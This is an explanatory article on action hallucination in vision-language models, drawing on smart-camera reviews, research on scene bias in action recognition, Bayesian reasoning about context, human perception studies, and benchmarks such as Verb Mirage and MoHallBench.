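# Hallucinated actions in vision-language models: inferring what people do from their surroundings

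## What the error looks like and how these models see

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, search video and describe what a camera has recorded. The descriptions are often right, but a recurring fault is action hallucination, in which the model describes a person doing something that the image or video does not show. The surroundings often explain which action the model describes. For example, it may say that someone is cooking when they are only standing in a kitchen.

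A doorbell camera gave a clear example of this error in late 2025. For *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, a hands-on test for the technology site The Verge, Tuohy filled her house with Google Nest cameras and left them running for 72 hours. Gemini for Home, the AI layer Google had just added to its cameras and speakers, wrote a short description of what each camera recorded. While a package sat on her doorstep waiting to be collected, the alerts described anyone who approached the door as delivering a package, though nobody was.

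Google had advertised this step from detecting objects to recognizing events. Its launch post, *Gemini for Home*, contrasts old alerts such as "package detected" with software that can recognize that a delivery driver is placing a package on the porch and walking away. A scene in which a visitor walks up to a box already on the step differs only in that the visitor doesn't put it there.

Tuohy found the live alerts mostly accurate. She counted two major errors, the other being a dog misidentified as a fox. The evening summaries, which the software builds from the day's descriptions, were less accurate, and she estimated that about 80 percent were correct. In one, the software described a pizza oven as arriving when she was taking it away.

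Other people who tried the product ran into similar things. Whitwam (2025), in *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, wrote that "a person holding anything in the backyard is doing yardwork." A columnist at 9to5Google got an alert that his wife was placing a package on the porch when she was taking out the trash. Nor is Google alone in this. To Vima's *security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense* collects stories from owners of Wyze, Ring and Blink cameras, among them a woman in Florida whose camera reported a person jumping from the roof of a house. She had stood up quickly on her porch. (She thought the porch screen might have distorted the picture, so the surroundings may have had little to do with that one.)

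These are anecdotes, mostly from gadget writers watching for mistakes, and they give no usable error rate. A more favourable review, Tom's Guide's *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo*, compared cameras from six companies and found Gemini's descriptions "pretty accurate", though it reports no trial with a package left waiting. Google has also kept changing the product. Tuohy's cameras analysed only video, but descriptions can now include sounds such as footsteps and breaking glass, according to *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026).

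The descriptions are also used for more than they were in 2025. Google (2026) announced in its release notes for May 27 that an event a camera detects can start an automation elsewhere in the house. Its suggested triggers include "Amazon delivery" and "Person takes out the trash", which are similar to two of the events that the testers saw described wrongly. A falsely reported delivery could therefore now set off other devices. Google advises users to describe only things the camera can clearly see, which is easier for a red BMW, another of its suggestions, than for a delivery.

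### From pixels to a sentence

Gemini's internals may differ in detail, but most open research models follow the same general approach. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a version of it for video in *MASH-VLM*.

The first part is a vision encoder, a neural network that divides each picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A picture 224 pixels on a side, cut into 14-pixel-wide squares, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Another layer then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the converted lists and the pieces of words in the same way, and both are called tokens.

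The language model receives the picture tokens and the tokens of the user's question, and it generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. An operation called attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes anew for each input. The word after "a person is" can therefore depend on the patches showing the hands, the patches showing the box, and the words already written.

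This procedure does not require a verb to be based on any particular image patch. When the input contains a person, a porch and a box, "delivering" may be probable because the hands are letting go of the box or because people, porches and boxes often appeared with deliveries in the training data, and the output sentence is the same either way.

Video makes this harder because it contains so many frames. A 20-second clip at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, which at 256 tokens each comes to more than 150,000 tokens. Developers therefore usually sample a small number of frames and often compress those as well. The test clips that Bae and colleagues collected last 17.8 seconds on average. A model that took eight evenly spaced frames from such a clip would get one about every 2.2 seconds, and a person can put down a box and straighten up in less time than that. The model might be left with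 a single image of someone standing next to a box, which is consistent with a delivery, a collection or a neighbour ringing the bell.

So a video model has to recover movement from the differences between stills. Bae and colleagues build some of this into their model. They make one set of tokens for what the scene looks like, as many as there are patches in a frame, and a second set for how it changes over time. The second set has three parts:

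- one summary token per frame, taken from the vision encoder;
- one token per frame that averages all of its patches;
- one token for each pair of neighbouring frames, which averages the difference between them.

For T frames, this gives T + T + (T − 1) = 3T − 1 tokens. With eight frames and the 256-patch grid from above, the model would have 256 tokens for the scene's appearance and 23 for how it changes over time. The counts don't show which set influences the answer more. But averaging over the whole frame captures small movements only coarsely, since a hand letting go of a parcel changes just a few of the 256 patches. Many other video models have no difference tokens and compare frames only through attention.

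The product around the model can remove more information. Google told Whitwam that it sends Gemini only clips of events, not all of a camera's footage. If a package is put on the step in the morning and a neighbour calls in the afternoon, the afternoon clip shows both the package and the neighbour, but not how the package got there. The householder remembers, but a model given only that clip cannot find out. The accurate description would be a dull one, of a person walking up to a door with a package beside it.

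### Why a verb is harder to check than a noun

Researchers have studied a related error, object hallucination, much more. In this error, a model names things that are not in the picture. Whitwam's cameras also did this, sending alerts about a person in an empty room. Bae and colleagues cite several benchmarks for object hallucination in still images and note that researchers have studied hallucination in video models considerably less.

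Part of the reason is probably that nouns are easier to check. To check whether a photograph contains a dog, someone looks for a region with a dog in it. One frame is enough, and two people will mostly agree. A verb has no region of its own. Whether a woman is delivering a box depends on her posture, whether her hands are touching the box, and what happens to it next.

A still image can at least show posture and contact. Tuohy tried to get the software to report that she was holding a knife, and at one point brandished it at the camera. The descriptions used words like "chopping" and "carving" but didn't mention the knife. A knife suggests chopping, but a person chopping holds the blade down over food, not up at a camera. This case is less clear than the doorbell one because Google may deliberately keep weapons out of its descriptions. Tuohy asked the company about this but had not received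 an answer when she published.

Change over time is harder to identify because a still image can omit it. Whether her pizza oven is arriving or leaving, the video shows the same object, person and doorway, and a few frames of one event could pass for frames of the other in reverse order. A summary could therefore identify all three correctly and still get the direction of the event wrong.

Ruling out an action is harder still. Checking that a photograph contains no dog means searching one image, but checking that nobody put down a package means searching the whole period, and a model that sees only a sample of frames can't check what happened between them. The exception is a video with no people in it, where the absence of a person is enough to rule out any human action. Yet when Bae and colleagues showed existing video models a snow-covered mountain with nobody on it, the models answered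 that a person was skiing or snowboarding there.

The two errors can also be hard to separate. The 9to5Google columnist blamed most of his false alerts on objects that the software had mislabelled. If it mistook the trash for a package, then "placing a package on the porch" described the action fairly and only misnamed the object. The doorbell case is more useful here because the software correctly identified both the package and the person, so a mislabelled object can't explain the error.

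### History: action classifiers and their backgrounds

The error is older than vision-language models. In the 2010s, researchers trained action classifiers, networks that take a short clip and choose one label from a fixed list. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, argued that such a network can choose the right label for the wrong reason. It may label a clip "giving a lecture" because there is a whiteboard, whatever the person is doing. In their example of a wrong label, a network that relies on the scene may label a man singing on a baseball field as playing baseball.

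Choi and colleagues measured how accurately actions could be identified from the background alone in UCF-101, a standard collection of 13,320 clips in 101 action classes. They used a network that other researchers had trained to recognise kinds of places, with no training on actions, to convert the clips into lists of 2,048 numbers. They then trained a linear classifier, the simplest kind, to name the action from these numbers. It was right 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for guessing. They report the logarithm of the ratio, log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09. A collection whose backgrounds contained no information about the action would score 0.

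The result describes the clips more than any one action classifier. It shows how accurate a network could be while ignoring what people were doing, but not how many networks did ignore it. The figure may also somewhat overstate how much the background alone reveals. Choi and colleagues do not describe blanking out the people for this measurement, so the features could have included some information about bodies and clothing. Even allowing for that, a majority of right answers is a lot for features meant to tell places apart.

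The same team then tried to train a video network not to rely on scenes. They penalized it when its internal features revealed the kind of place, and when it was confident about the action in clips with the people blanked out. The first penalty largely removed information about the place from the features. A separate classifier could originally identify the kind of place from them 29.7 percent of the time, and afterwards only 2.9 percent, with chance at 0.3. The team then fine-tuned the network on other collections and compared it with a version trained without the penalties.

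| Collection | Accuracy without the penalties | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| HMDB-51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The gains are modest, and Choi and colleagues concede that they started from weak baseline models. How the gains vary across datasets is more informative than their size. The network gained 2.5 points from a base of 18 on Diving48, which consists entirely of dives in similar settings, so the background hardly helps to distinguish the classes. It gained one point from a base of 83.5 on UCF-101, where the setting often reveals the action. Across the splits of the three datasets, the relative gain shrank as the scene bias grew, with a correlation of −0.896. A test set in which settings and actions nearly always match can hardly reveal whether a network relies on the setting.

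These classifiers had to pick a label from a list that contained only actions, so any label they gave to a clip of someone standing idle on a basketball court was wrong. Vision-language models are not restricted to such a list, and can describe a person as standing next to a package and doing nothing with it.

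## When an inference from context is justified

Whether a described action is a hallucination depends on what the image or video shows, so a true description can still be an error. Suppose a courier sets a package on the step and the camera starts recording only as she turns to leave. A model that describes her putting the package down is right about what happened, but the recording does not show it. The recording has to be the standard because readers take the description as an account of what the camera recorded.

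The definition does not specify why a model names an absent action. The cause may be a context cue, meaning anything in the input other than the person's own movement or posture that suggests an action, such as an object, a place or a sound. The model may also misread a blurred arm. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, calls the error context-driven fabrication when objects or a place prompt it.

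### The survey's checklist

Huang and colleagues sort errors by whether the video contains visual evidence for what the model describes. If the evidence is there but the model gets its order, duration or count wrong, or confuses one person or scene with another, they call the error dynamic distortion. If there is no clear visual evidence and the statement comes from learned associations or the soundtrack, they call it content fabrication. Context-driven fabrication is content fabrication that comes from associations with objects and scenes.

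Their example is the sentence "The person is standing up." If the video shows someone sitting down, the model has reversed the direction of the movement, and the error is a dynamic distortion. If the video shows no movement between sitting and standing, the error is a content fabrication.

An action that happens during a cut is harder to classify. Suppose a video shows a woman sitting in a chair, then cuts to her standing. She never visibly rises, so the checklist suggests that a model reporting "she stood up" has fabricated the action. But she must have stood up, and few viewers would object to the report. The survey's general definition wouldn't count it as an error either, because it requires output to "contradict" what the video shows, and this report doesn't. For context-driven fabrication, Huang and colleagues require only that the action "lacks visual support" and that associated objects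 or scenes trigger the claim. The two standards can therefore give different results when a video neither shows an action nor rules it out.

### Contradicting the input and going beyond it

A description contradicts a video when both cannot be right, as when the model reports a delivery but the video shows the visitor's empty hands all the way from the gate to the door and back. A description goes beyond a video when the video neither confirms the action nor rules it out, perhaps because the visitor's back hides her hands. Annotators can score a contradiction by pointing to the frames that rule the action out. When no frames confirm or exclude the action, they have to decide how much inference to allow.

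Research groups use different rules for when an inference from context is justified. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, collected 20,000 answers to questions about images and had three people mark the errors in each. They told the annotators to treat a factual claim as a hallucination if it could not be verified from the image, but to leave hedged wording such as "it looks like" unmarked. A grading prompt in *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) instead exempts claims that "a reasonable inference" supports. If an image shows a man standing at a stove with his back to the camera, "He is cooking" would be an error under the annotators' rule but could pass under the grading prompt. A model's measured error rate therefore depends partly on which rule is used.

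A fixed rule doesn't remove the disagreement. Mickus and colleagues distinguish invention, where the thing described is not in the image, from mischaracterization, where it is in the image but described wrongly. This resembles the survey's distinction between fabrication and distortion. Confusion between invention and mischaracterization was one of the main reasons the annotators' labels differed from those that human writers or an automatic judge had assigned beforehand.

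In one of their examples, a model asked in French what the black sheep was doing answered that it was grazing, and cited its lowered head as evidence. The automatic judge classified this as a mischaracterization, while all three annotators marked invented content. One annotator marked the whole answer and another marked four phrases. All three included the words for "black sheep", so the picture probably has no black sheep, and the question probably led the model to invent both the animal and its activity.

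It helps to split an answer into claims. "A person is delivering a package" claims that there is a person, that there is a package, and that the person is delivering it, and perhaps only the last claim is wrong. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) takes this approach to object hallucination. It treats an answer as a sequence of claims, each with its own probability given the image, the question and the earlier claims, and notes that a model can give a claim a high probability even when the image offers little evidence for it. Such a claim lacks grounding, meaning that it doesn't depend on evidence in the input. The paper's standard is that claims be "sufficiently grounded", but someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

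### Errors that look similar

A model that reports a throw when the video shows a catch has misread a real movement, and the surroundings may have had nothing to do with the mistake. The bare definition would still include this error, because the throw did not occur. One way to distinguish a misread movement from an action inferred from context is to change the surroundings. A model that confuses throwing with catching should still do so in front of a blank wall, whereas the false delivery in the doorbell story should become less likely once someone removes the package.

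A model can also report the right actions in the wrong order. If a man makes coffee and then toast, and the model reports the toast first, every action it names is still in the video. But reversing some actions turns them into others, as with sitting down and standing up. Huang and colleagues classify mistakes about the direction of motion as errors of event order. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), in its instructions for writing false descriptions, counts "opening a door" changed to "closing a door" as an action error and excludes changes of temporal order. Two published rates of action error may therefore cover different mistakes. A missing step is a clearer case. *MoHallBench* (2026) tests for it by cutting an expected step out of a video and asking whether it occurred.

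Robotics researchers use "action hallucination" in a different sense. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) study models that output movements for a robot to carry out. They define an action as hallucinated if carrying it out from the robot's current state would violate physical or environmental constraints, for example by moving the robot through a solid obstacle. The fault is in what the robot does, and it can occur even if the robot has perfect information about its surroundings.

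In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a software agent clicking a button that does not exist, which they distinguish from merely wrong actions, such as navigating to the wrong page. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that 32.6 percent of 2,071 web actions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, were absent from the list of actions it had to choose from. The invented actions often targeted a "Search" or "Explore" element. This somewhat resembles the doorstep error, since one expects a website to have a search box. But the 32.6 percent measures fabricated commands, not how often a model misdescribes a person.

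### Context as evidence

The best argument for inferring actions from context is that surroundings do carry information about them. Choi and colleagues' result on backgrounds suggested this, and Naver Labs Europe, a research laboratory, found the same on Kinetics, a large collection of action videos. In its paper *Towards understanding human actions out of context with the Mimetics dataset*, a classifier retrained on videos with the people masked out still named the action correctly 65 percent of the time.

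Removing the background makes actions harder to recognize in ordinary videos. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, gave an action classifier videos with everything except the person removed. Its accuracy on 50 classes of ordinary Kinetics videos fell from 49.9 to 23.5 percent, but on videos that place a person from one clip against the background of another, it rose from 9.6 to 23.3 percent. The background misleads a model when it doesn't match the action, but most cooking takes place in kitchens, so a model that ignored kitchens would do worse in ordinary use.

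Bayes' rule says how much weight the surroundings should get once other evidence is available. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who come to a certain door are delivering something. Suppose also that the camera sees empty hands in 5 percent of deliveries (the courier has already put the package down, say) and in 90 percent of other visits. These numbers are invented for illustration. The probability that a visitor with empty hands is making a delivery is then

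P(delivery | empty hands) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.03 / 0.39 ≈ 0.08

Counting visitors gives the same answer. Of 100 visitors, 60 are delivering, and 3 of those have empty hands. Among the other 40 visitors, 36 have empty hands. That makes 39 people with empty hands, of whom 3 are delivering, or about 8 percent. Of the 61 visitors carrying something, 57 are delivering, or 93 percent.

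The 60 percent is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the hands. A model can reasonably start from it but should revise it once the hands are visible. A model that called every visitor a courier would be right 60 times in 100. One that judged by whether the visitor's hands held anything would be right 93 times, 57 of them for people carrying something and 36 for people carrying nothing.

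The prior also has to fit the situation. Although packages and deliveries go together, the package already on the step in the doorbell story could well have been evidence against the next visitor being a courier, because the day's delivery may already have come. If the right prior is 10 percent, seeing empty hands lowers the probability to 0.6 percent.

Weak evidence should move the estimate less. If the picture is so blurred that hands look empty in 50 percent of deliveries and 70 percent of other visits, apparently empty hands lower the probability of a delivery only from 60 to 52 percent. It is therefore reasonable, up to a point, for a model to rely on context when the image is unclear.

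There is some evidence that models do weigh expectation against clarity in this way, though it comes from objects. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on images that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model gave the expected answer when it had no image. With the image, the models favoured what it showed in 64 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. To measure what tipped the balance, the researchers fitted this formula:

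logit P(image wins) = a log τ − b π + c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, τ is the clarity of the image, and π is the strength of the model's expectation without the image. Bayes' rule has a similar form because it multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In the doorstep example, the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.05/0.90) = 1/12, again a probability of about 8 percent. For ten of the eleven models, both a and b were clearly above zero.

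That is roughly the right form, but the weights may still be wrong. The two factors together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation in cases held back for testing, and Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the weighting was optimal. When a picture clearly shows an eagle, a model should nearly always answer "eagle", even if it expected a parrot. The models followed expectation over the image in 18 to 36 percent of conflicts, which suggests that they give expectation too much weight, at least for objects.

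### What the question asks for

Even a correct probability can lead to a bad description. If a clip shows a woman carrying a box to the door and ends there, a delivery is 93 percent likely under the figures above. But a model that reports a delivery as something the camera recorded presents an inference as an observation. The same inference would be a good answer to a question about what is probably happening.

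| What the clip shows | Probability of a delivery | "What do you see?" | "What is probably happening?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor whose hands are out of view | 60% | Someone walking up to the door | Possibly a delivery |
| A visitor carrying a box | 93% | Someone carrying a box to the door | Very likely a delivery |
| A visitor with empty hands | 8% | Someone with empty hands walking up to the door | Probably some other kind of visit |

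The first row applies if the camera loses sight of the hands as often in deliveries as in other visits, which leaves the prior unchanged. A phone alert doesn't show a question, but most people would read it as an answer to "What do you see?" The annotation rule that exempts "it looks like" fits this distinction, since readers can tell from the hedged wording that the model is inferring.

The wording of a question changes what models answer. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, videos with swapped backgrounds and five possible actions for each. When told to consider only the person, it chose the action that matched the background 4.75 percentage points less often than when asked a neutral question. The best of 20 prompts that another model wrote and revised reduced these errors by 9.85 points. Telling it to consider only the background made them more frequent.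 Some of the errors on the neutral question may therefore occur because the model interprets the question more loosely than the researchers intended, but the improvements are too small for that to be the main explanation.

There is not always a clear line between seeing and inferring. "Stirring a pot" is close to what a camera records, while "making soup for the family" adds a purpose. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that models infer such intentions from associations with context.

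### How people use context

People also rely on context. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) showed 28 people 50 action videos in three versions, with five possible answers for each. They trained image classifiers on the same collection, and the table compares people with the classifier that used single frames.

| Version of the video | People | Classifier |
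|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 52.5% |
| Body only, on black | 94% | 20% |
| Background only, body removed | 76% | 40% |

Guessing would give 20 percent, so the classifier got no useful information from the body alone, while people could largely do without the background. The 76 percent probably overstates how much the background reveals, because the wrong answers were random actions that the setting could often rule out. The 94 percent may also be slightly high, because everyone had already seen the backgrounds of the same videos before seeing only the body. The classifier was also much simpler than a vision-language model.

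Context matters more to people when they can't see the action well. In *What's she doing in the kitchen?*, Wurm and Schubotz (2016) filmed 30 actions, such as hammering and cracking an egg, in an office, a kitchen and a workshop, and against a plain white background. They pixelated the hands and objects so only coarse arm movements remained. The 44 people in the analysis named 54 percent of the actions correctly when the room suited the action, 44 percent when it didn't, and 43 percent against the white background.

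A room that fit the action raised accuracy by about ten points, and with a room that didn't fit, accuracy was no lower than with no room at all. Unfitting rooms did slow people down, by about 0.12 seconds compared with the white background. They also slowed people down in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which the actions were in plain view. This pattern is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, under which context counts for more as the direct evidence gets worse. But the accuracy figures don't show what people answered when they were wrong, so some may well have named a kitchen action because they saw a kitchen. The balance between context and direct evidence also varies with the action. *Actions at a glance* (Reger, Vrabie and colleagues, 2025) suggests that objects may be crucial for recognizing tool use and matter less for waving.

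People can also report moments they never saw. In Strickland and Keil's *Event completion* (2011), 58 adults watched videos of about 30 seconds in which someone kicked, threw or hit an object. The researchers had cut the moment of contact or release, an average of about 11 frames (less than 0.4 seconds), from half of the videos each person saw. One group then saw the object fly off. Another saw irrelevant footage from the same place, and a third saw the first group's video segments in reverse order. Afterwards, everyone looked at still pictures and said whether each had appeared in the video.

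| Wrongly reported seeing the missing moment | Object flies off | Irrelevant footage | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 74% | 51% | 47% |
| Second experiment, 58 adults and new videos | 55% | 28% | 27% |

The groups did not differ reliably in their errors on other pictures that had never appeared, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the gap. The mistake also developed quickly. In the first experiment, the rate was 78 percent when the missing moment was the first picture shown, about one second after the video ended.

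Strickland and Keil's participants made a sound inference, since a ball that flies off after a run-up has almost certainly been kicked, but they wrongly reported seeing the kick. A model makes a similar mistake when it states a probable action as an observed one, though the similarity doesn't justify reporting a delivery by someone with empty hands. The participants also answered from memory, whereas a video model still has its sampled frames when it answers.

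The human error may also have a different source. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, a follow-up with three experiments, found that people filled in the missing moment equally often in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, so they evidently don't need to have learned which actions go with which settings. A model that reports a delivery because packages and deliveries often appeared together in its training data would be relying on that kind of learning.

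## Objects that suggest an action

People often hold a cup because they are about to drink from it. A vision-language model shown a photograph of someone holding a cup may therefore wrongly describe the person as drinking, or perhaps as washing the cup. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error with questions that keep the object and change the verb.

The questions are based on HICO, a collection of 47,000 photographs of people with everyday objects. Its labels combine 117 verbs with 80 kinds of object to give 600 actions. For a photograph of a person holding a cup, the questions might be "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?" Recognizing the cup is not enough to answer both correctly. The absent actions are always ones that people do perform with the object.

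The test has about 47,000 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is no for about two thirds of them. Another 16,600 are multiple choice, each with one action that HICO lists for the photograph and three that it doesn't.

### Saying yes to absent actions

LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model from 2023, answered yes to 97 percent of the questions about actions that were present (its recall), but only 41 percent of its yes answers were correct (its precision). A model that answered yes to every question would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of about 33 percent, so LLaVA-1.5 did only a little better.

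These figures also give an estimate of how often a model accepts an absent action. Out of 300 questions, about 100 concern actions that are present, and LLaVA-1.5 answers yes to 97 of them. If those 97 are 41 percent of its yes answers, it must answer yes about 237 times in all. The other 140 yes answers are to the 200 questions about absent actions, so it accepts about 70 percent of the absent actions. The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for the other models.

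| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Absent actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52% | 97% | 41% | about 70% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 97% | 45% | about 59% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 63% | 96% | 47% | about 53% |
| InstructBLIP | 73% | 87% | 56% | about 34% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76% | 94% | 58% | about 33% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 87% | 62% | about 26% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 81% | 85% | 67% | about 21% |

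A model that always answered no would be right about 67 percent of the time, more often than the first three models were. All seven are small open models from 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models from that period, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only on a sample of 100 questions.

A somewhat newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 73.8 percent. Wang and colleagues compare this with its 85.9 percent on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects, and conclude that verbs are harder. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a smaller share of POPE's questions, only half, concern absent things, and this raises precision. Qwen2-VL-7B has an F1 of 72 percent in the table's test. If it behaved the same way on 100 questions about present actions and 100 about absent ones, it would give 94 correct yes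 answers and 33 wrong yes answers, for an F1 of about 83 percent.

### Object names and common verbs

Wang and colleagues then removed the object's name from the questions, so a model had to choose between "holding" and "washing" without any mention of a cup. All seven models did worse on the multiple-choice version. Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 71.5 to 65.3 percent and LLaVA-1.5 from 57.4 to 51.0, while mPLUG-Owl2 lost only 1.3 points.

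The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on objects to understand verbs. But the name may just help a model find where to look, as it would help a person. In the original version, all four options name the same object, so a model can't get the answer from the name alone. The yes-or-no results are mixed. Removing the name lowered Molmo-7B-D's score from 59 to 46 percent but raised LLaVA-1.5's from 52 to 59.

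The results for common and rare verbs are better evidence of a co-occurrence prior, a learned tendency to predict an action from an object because the two often appeared together in training. Models tended to accept common verbs for actions that were absent from the image and to reject rare verbs for actions that were present. In the questions without object names, the common verbs were "hold", "ride", "sit on", "straddle" and "carry", which make up half of HICO's verb labels. In the questions with object names, an action counted as rare if it made up less than 20 percent of the labels for its object.

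A general tendency to answer yes would not produce this difference, since it would affect rare and common verbs alike. However, the frequencies come from HICO and only approximate those in the models' training data.

Wang and colleagues also corrupted the photographs with noise that affected each pixel with a probability of 75 percent. On multiple-choice questions without object names, MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's score fell from 60.8 to 40.5 percent, but LLaVA-1.5's fell only from 51.0 to 50.0 percent. LLaVA-1.5 may have been relying mostly on coarse features that survive the noise, such as which large objects are present. If so, fine details like the position of the fingers on a cup contributed little to its answers even when the picture was clear.

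### Actions that nobody labelled

HICO's labels are incomplete, so we can't assume that every unlisted action is absent. *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025) examines HICO-DET, a version of HICO that also marks where the people and objects are. In one photograph, a person partway between an airplane and the ground could be boarding or leaving, but the labels list only one of these actions, so a model that names the other gets no credit. Two actions can also both be correct, as when a person holds a knife and cuts with it.

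Lei and colleagues built a new test from 1,274 of these photographs. They added clearly visible actions that the labels had missed and checked by hand that the options marked wrong were wrong. On this test, large vision-language models did about as well as programs built specifically to recognize what people do with objects, and sometimes better. On the original HICO-DET, the vision-language models had scored around 15 percent, against just under 50 for the specialized programs. The new test also changed the format from naming actions out of a long list to choosing among four options, so the corrected labels explain only part of the improvement.

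Missing labels matter more for the better models. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of the supposedly absent actions in the Verb Mirage test were really present, and models accepted these as often as they accept the labelled ones, LLaVA-1.5's acceptance rate for truly absent actions would be 67 percent instead of 70, but MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's would fall from 21 percent to 14. Label errors therefore can't explain most of LLaVA-1.5's errors, but they might explain a good part of the best model's.

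### Measuring how strongly an object suggests an action

For questions about absent actions, Wang and colleagues chose verbs at random from those that suit the object. *MoHallBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, instead uses adversarial negatives, which are questions about actions that the context makes likely but that do not occur. It contains 40,493 questions and 11,306 video clips averaging about eight seconds. Besides objects, it covers places, neighbouring steps in a sequence, missing endings and actions that resemble each other.

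The object questions use Charades, a collection of videos of household activities, and cover 38 objects and 33 verbs. Two numbers describe how strongly an object suggests a verb. One is the conditional probability of the verb v given the object o, or the share of the object's labelled actions that use that verb:

P(v | o) = N(o, v) / N(o)

Here N(o, v) is the number of times the verb occurs with the object, and N(o) is the total number of actions with the object. This number has a drawback. People hold nearly everything, so "holding" has a high probability for many objects without telling us much about any of them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the probability with P(v), the verb's share of all actions:

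PMI(o, v) = log [P(v | o) / P(v)]

PMI is positive if the verb is more common with this object than overall, zero if it is equally common, and negative if it is less common. The following invented counts give an example.

| Object | Holding | Putting down | Drinking from | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 45 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Book | 35 | 25 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Towel | 40 | 25 | 0 | 35 | 100 |
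| All | 120 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 300 |

Holding and drinking are about equally probable for a cup, at 0.45 and 0.40. But holding makes up 120/300 = 0.40 of all actions, so its PMI with cups is log(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.12, using natural logarithms. Drinking makes up only 40/300 ≈ 0.13 of all actions, so its PMI is log(0.40/0.133) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Putting down has a negative PMI, log(0.10/0.20) ≈ −0.69, because it is half as common with cups as overall.

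In the real Charades counts, drinking makes up 25 percent of the actions with a cup, glass or bottle. Its PMI of 4.43 means that it is about 84 times as common among these actions as among all actions. Sitting makes up 97 percent of the actions with a chair but has a lower PMI, 2.52, because people in Charades also sit on other things.

The benchmark uses clips in which a person does something relatively unusual with an object, from the less frequent half of that object's actions. It pairs each clip with a question about an action that has a high probability and a positive PMI but is missing from the clip. For example, a video of someone washing a cup might be paired with a question about drinking from it. This is a good way to expose a co-occurrence prior, but the error rates don't carry over to ordinary video, in which people mostly use objects in the usual ways.

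### What the video models answered

The tests covered ten open video models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each using 32 frames per clip. Each question came in a direct form, such as "Does the video show someone drinking from a cup?", and a negated form asking whether it shows no one doing so. Scores are averages over the two forms, so a model that answers yes to everything gets 50 percent.

The models scored between 70 and 90 percent on actions that were present and between 28 and 51 percent on absent ones, with eight of the ten below 50 on the absent actions. A bias towards answering "yes" can't push the average below 50, because it helps on the negated questions as much as it hurts on the direct ones. To score lower, a model has to affirm the absent action in both forms, answering yes to the direct question and no to the negated one.

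The multiple-choice questions separate the effect of the object from that of the typical action. Each offers the correct action, two absent actions with the same object (one typical and one chosen at random), and "None of these". All ten models chose the typical action more often than the random one, but the gap varied a lot. LLaVA-Video-7B chose the typical action 39.6 percent of the time and the random one 11.3 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B chose them 29.7 and 8.6 percent of the time, and Qwen2-VL-7B chose them 14.9 and 14.5 percent of the time.

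A more detailed analysis of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from 2025, divides the absent actions into four groups by their probability given the object.

| P(v \| o) | Correct, direct question | Correct, negated question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.28 | 70.8% | 43.8% | 57.3% |
| 0.28 to 0.51 | 60.4% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.51 to 0.74 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 0.74 to 0.97 | 27.1% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

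The model gets worse at rejecting an absent action as the object makes that action more probable, and nearly all of the decline occurs between the second and third groups. The groups are probably small, since all eight percentages for the two question forms are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each group has 48 absent actions or a multiple of 48. Even with 48, a 34-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the top groups may cover few kinds of action. The published examples with probabilities above 0.74 are grasping a doorknob, sitting in a chair, sitting on a sofa and watching television, so some of the fall could be due to something particular to sitting or watching.

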